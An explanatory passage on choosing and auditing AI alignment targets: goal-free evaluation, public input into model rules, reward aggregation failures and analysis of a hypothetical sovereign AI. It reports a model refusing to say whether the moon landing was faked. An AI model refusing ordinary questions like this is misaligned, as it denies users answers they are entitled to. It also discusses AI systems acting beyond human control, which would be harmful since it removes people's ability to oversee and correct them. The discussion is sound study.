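The earlier checks compare an objective with a measure closer to the intended goal, so they work only if people agree on the goal. When researchers compared hospital patients' risk scores with their illnesses, they assumed that extra care should go to the sickest. If the hospital had only wanted to reduce spending, predicted cost would have been a sensible label, and counting illnesses would have been a poor way to check it. People who disagree about the goal will usually disagree about the reference measure too, and an auditor has no special authority to choose for them.

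Suppose the managers of a help desk want lower costs, the customers want their problems solved and the staff want fewer angry calls. An auditor can find out how the assistant affects each group and look for what they agree on, even if she can't say whether the number of closed tickets is the right target for all of them.

### Evaluating without the stated goals

In 1972 the philosopher Michael Scriven, who evaluated educational programmes, proposed *goal-free evaluation*, in which the evaluator avoids learning what a programme is supposed to achieve. She finds out what effects it has and on whom, then judges those effects against the needs of the people affected. Scriven thought evaluators who know the goals look mainly for the intended effects and dismiss the rest as side effects, even when those matter more.

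A goal-free evaluator at the help desk would know only that customers talk to an assistant. She would read conversations, interview customers and staff, and trace people who had stopped writing in. She might find effects that are missing from the company's list of aims: some customers can now repair their own printers, older customers have started asking their grandchildren instead, and the telephone staff now get only the most difficult callers.

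Critics objected that somebody still has to decide which effects are good. An evaluator who ignores the company's goals may replace them with her own, and nobody chose her to set them. Scriven replied that the standard is what the affected people need, which the evaluator has to establish with evidence. Needs differ from wants, since a diabetic may need a diet he doesn't want.

This reply works well for basic needs, such as a working printer on the day a tax return is due. It works less well when people disagree about what the needs are. Some say that customers need to learn how to fix the fault, others that they need someone to fix it for them. The evaluator's record of effects is useful to both sides, but her verdict may not be. She can also read the company's goals afterwards and compare them with what she found, whereas an evaluator who starts with the goals can't forget them.

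### The operator's goals and society's

Some disputes arise because a system affects people other than those who run it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls a system *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *socially aligned* if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

Korinek and Balwit describe a developer who wants to screen job applications without racial bias and leaves race out of the data. The system infers race from names, addresses and colleges, and still makes biased decisions. The developer has failed to meet his own goal, so he has good reason to fix the system. In another example, a developer trains a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, and he leaves it unchanged even after learning that it has greatly increased political polarisation. The objective matches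 his own goal, so a better measure of engagement would not help anyone else. Korinek and Balwit look to laws, social norms, markets and system design to deal with such conflicts.

An auditor should say whose goal she checked the objective against. If the assistant closes tickets by sending customers to the printer manufacturer's hotline, the company using the assistant may be satisfied while the manufacturer pays for the extra calls.

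Society's goals are much harder to write down than a company's. Korinek and Balwit consider a complete ranking of outcomes by everyone's welfare ideal but unattainable in practice, so they settle for a partial ranking, which compares some outcomes and leaves others unranked. For example, most people would agree that solving more customers' problems without making anyone wait longer is an improvement, but they may disagree about a change that helps customers with simple faults and harms those with complicated ones.

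### Asking the public

In 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. They didn't read the Spec. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer was a matter of opinion, and explained the rankings. A reasoning model called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same responses according to the Spec.

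On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training. An auditor could have the same model rank the responses without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be weak evidence that the Spec matches public opinion.

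OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes. A reasoning model proposed some and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with the participants. A researcher proposed others after reading the participants' explanations. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others to later work and rejected others, either on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less willing to change higher-authority rules. It also noted that participants had judged single responses without weighing wider risks, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. That is a fair reason for caution, but the company still decided which public preferences counted. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals,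 so it can't be sure that the changes reflected what they meant.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had the public supply the rules. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements, to contribute 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

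They then used the votes to sort participants into two groups with similar opinions, and scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose 95% of a group of 900 people support a rule, but only 40% of a group of 100 do. Overall support is 89.5%, but the consensus score is only 0.38, so the smaller group can keep the rule out. The cut-off was about 0.72, which requires roughly 85% support in each group if both support the rule equally. With three groups, the same cut-off would have required about 90% in each. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public text would contain 95 ideas, the same number as the constitution Anthropic was using at the time. They also merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for training.

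About half the ideas in the public text were also in Anthropic's. The public text emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and it tended to describe good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each text and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public model was less biased in all nine categories of a social bias test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

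On political questions, the public model's answers were slightly less like those of American political groups across the spectrum. The researchers believe this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Declining is consistent with rules that call for impartiality, but the result shows that a model trained on the public's rules may not reflect the public's opinions. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules.

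Surveys like these can show where a specification differs from a particular group's preferences, and which rules have wide support. They can't show whether those preferences are right, or what would happen if a model acted on them in millions of conversations. Some answers may not reflect a stable preference, as happens with the ratings used to train reward models. Neither sample represents people who were never eligible to take part.

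Selecting rules by consensus also favors vague rules, because they are easier to agree on. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the example "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can vote for this rule and want opposite answers to a question about abortion. More specific rules on abortion would probably divide the groups and be left out of the text, but the model would still have to answer the question.

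### Combining people's choices

Even when everyone's preferences are clear and stable, developers have to combine them into a single reward. It seems reasonable to require that if everybody prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward, which economists call *Pareto optimality*. In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that the usual way of fitting a reward to people's choices can violate this requirement.

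Suppose three people compare replies that differ in detail and warmth. Ana and Ben value a point of detail as much as a point of warmth. Cara prefers less detail and doesn't care about warmth. They compare two kinds of pairs, 100 of each.

| Difference between the two replies | Ana and Ben choose | Cara chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One has 1 more point of detail | The more detailed reply | The less detailed reply |
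| One has 1 more point of detail and 1 more of warmth | The more detailed, warmer reply | The less detailed, cooler reply |

The developer fits a reward that is a weighted sum of detail and warmth. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people choose a reply whose reward is *d* points higher with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

In both kinds of pair, two-thirds of the choices favour the more detailed reply, so *d* is ln 2, or about 0.69. An extra point of warmth makes no difference to the votes, so the fitted reward adds 0.69 for each point of detail and nothing for warmth.

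Suppose reply D has 1 point less detail than reply C and 2 points more warmth. Ana and Ben prefer D because it gains more warmth than it loses in detail, and Cara prefers it because it is less detailed. The reward is 0.69 higher for C. If the developer adds this pair to the data and refits the reward, C still leads by about 0.35. The votes record which reply each person preferred but not how strongly, and the 200 other pairs outweigh the one on which everyone agrees.

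A more flexible reward doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) constructs cases in which the best-fitting reward still violates a unanimous preference, even when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of a simple kind. The paper also treats the principles of a constitution as voters, in which case a response could earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

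They found that better data can help. They proved that, under idealised conditions, a fitted reward that is a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every mix of differences evenly and all the differences are the same size. In the example, the developer would need many more pairs that trade detail against warmth. Even then, the reward can go against a consistent majority.

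These proofs show that violations are possible but don't establish how common or serious they are. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the two responses on which everyone agrees are almost identical in the original construction. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) used real preference data that recorded each annotator's choices separately. They penalised the reward for each unanimous or majority preference it reversed. This produced 16.12% fewer violations than the standard method, so violations do occur in practice and most remained despite the penalty.

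Some conflicts have no solution. If a third of people rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. No reward can satisfy all three majorities.

An auditor can check for the clearest failures without taking sides by listing the pairs on which all the raters agreed and counting how many the reward ranks in the opposite order. This works best with a few raters or principles, because large groups are seldom unanimous.

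### Criteria for a proposed target

Klingefjord and colleagues use the term *alignment target* for the information that developers turn into a training objective, such as a constitution or a collection of comparisons. They propose six criteria for judging such a target.

| Criterion | What it requires | A difficulty they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | It gives useful guidance in particular situations | Short constitutions are vague about which principle should take priority |
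| Generalisable | Its values carry over to new situations | AI models face situations that no person has faced, such as talking to hundreds of millions of people |
| Scalable | It improves as more people contribute | Voting pulls the result towards average opinion and can lose expert knowledge |
| Robust | Powerful groups can't easily manipulate it | Someone could bribe the people who rate responses |
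| Legitimate | The people affected recognise and endorse its values | A small group of paid contractors often supplies the ratings |
| Auditable | People can trace a response back to the values behind it | A single comparison doesn't reveal which value it expresses |

These criteria are useful when people disagree about what the goal should be, because they may still agree that nobody should be able to buy influence over the result. But the criteria aren't neutral. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers may care little about legitimacy, and applying "improves" in the third row requires some way of telling wiser values from less wise ones.

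Klingefjord and his co-authors let participants judge which values are wiser. A chatbot first interviews people about what matters to them in a particular situation, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser for that situation, and the results form a network called a *moral graph*. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. This is encouraging evidence that participants saw the process as legitimate. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so the trial can't show whether a model trained on it would behave well.

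The criteria apply to how people set the target as well as to what it contains. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) argues that power lies in the process that sets the target, and that a full description of the target should include that process. OpenAI's internal review is one such process. Two companies could publish the same survey results and end up with different rules, depending on who decides what to adopt.

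### Looking for outcomes that almost everyone would reject

*Alignment target analysis* examines what would happen if an AI system successfully pursued a proposed target. It mainly concerns a *sovereign AI*, a hypothetical system powerful enough to act without any person or group directly controlling it. Proponents of the analysis try to find flaws in targets before anyone builds such a system, which they can do without knowing which target would be good.

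Their main case is a version of *coherent extrapolated volition*, an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Juggins summarises it, a superintelligent AI would do roughly what people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly. Because people might still want different things, the parliamentary version gives each person a simulated delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do.

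The argument against this version runs as follows.

1. Each delegate pursues what its person would want after this idealised reflection.
2. Among billions of people, some value hurting others for its own sake.
3. Under the negotiation rules, delegates will concede more to someone whose preferred outcome would hurt them more.
4. People who want to hurt others therefore gain extra influence, and those who want to do the most harm gain the most.
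5. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out whatever the delegates agree, so the result could be worse than extinction.

A simplified negotiation shows how the third step works. Suppose there are 100 delegates and, if they fail to agree, a lottery picks one of them and the AI carries out that delegate's favourite plan. Ninety-nine are ordinary. Each values its own plan at 100 and the other ordinary plans at 90. The last delegate wants everyone else to suffer, which the others value at −10,000. For an ordinary delegate, the lottery is worth

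(0.01 × 100) + (0.98 × 90) + (0.01 × −10,000) = −10.8

If all 100 delegates were ordinary, the lottery would be worth 90.1. With one cruel delegate it is worth −10.8, so the ordinary delegates would accept almost any deal worth more than that, even one certain to hurt them a little. If the cruel plan were ten times worse for them, the lottery would be worth −910.8 and they would accept much worse deals. The cruel delegate's threat makes these bargains possible, though that delegate might not get the best of them.

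According to the proponents, nobody noticed this flaw for many years, although the proposal was fairly prominent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested the negotiation rules for a person unsure which ethical theory to follow. The rules did little harm there, because hardly any ethical theory demands that followers of other theories suffer, but the flaw became serious when the delegates represented people.

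A defender could reply that people who understood themselves perfectly would no longer want to hurt anyone. That may be true of most people, but in the example a single exception is enough to change the negotiation. The defender would have to show that idealised reflection removes the wish to hurt others from almost everyone, or change the rules so that delegates gain nothing from such wishes.

Majority rule has a different flaw. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and slightly prefer that the other 49% suffer as much as possible. An AI that always chooses the option a majority prefers to every alternative would make the 49% suffer. In ordinary politics, such a majority would face difficulties, risks and resistance, but a sovereign AI might face none.

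An auditor can use both arguments to find a fault without an agreed goal, because people who disagree about almost everything else would reject these outcomes. The arguments are useful for ruling out bad targets, but they don't help much in choosing between two targets that each have many supporters.

### Does this work need doing now?

Proponents of analyzing targets early argue that the people in control might be in a hurry even if a limited AI had stopped rival projects. A coalition of governments might fear losing the next election, or a majority of voters might see its support shrinking, and either might launch an AI with the best target available while it still could. If someone had already found a flaw in that target, at least part of the group might hesitate. Others think the analysis can wait, because stopping rival projects would let humanity take as long as it liked to choose a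 target.

Another reply is that developers will build AI that follows instructions, which is easier and safer than giving a system humanity's values, and that this AI can help with the analysis later. The proponents say that this only postpones the choice, because people could later use an obedient AI to build a sovereign one. They also doubt that it could help much, since working out "what we want" requires a rule for settling disagreements between people, and that rule is what is in dispute. Without one, they argue, the AI couldn't recognise a bad target and might steer people towards it.

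The last part of that answer seems too strong. The proponents found the flaw in the parliamentary proposal without settling how to resolve every disagreement. An AI assistant could do the same by describing the outcome and letting people react to it. The proponents accept that a carefully designed assistant might help somewhat, but they doubt it would help enough to make today's work unnecessary.

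Others object that nobody should build a sovereign AI. One critic would keep powerful systems inside secure research laboratories. Another expects governments and armed forces to refuse to hand over power irreversibly, even to an AI that shared their values. The proponents reply that someone may build one anyway, and that one way to stop the project is to show its developer what success would lead to. People who want such a system and people who want to ban it can therefore work together on the analysis.

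The proponents don't estimate how likely anyone is to build a sovereign AI, so their argument can't show how much effort this work deserves compared with other AI safety research. But they know of nobody doing this work full time, and the parliamentary case suggests that a little careful reasoning can expose a very serious flaw.
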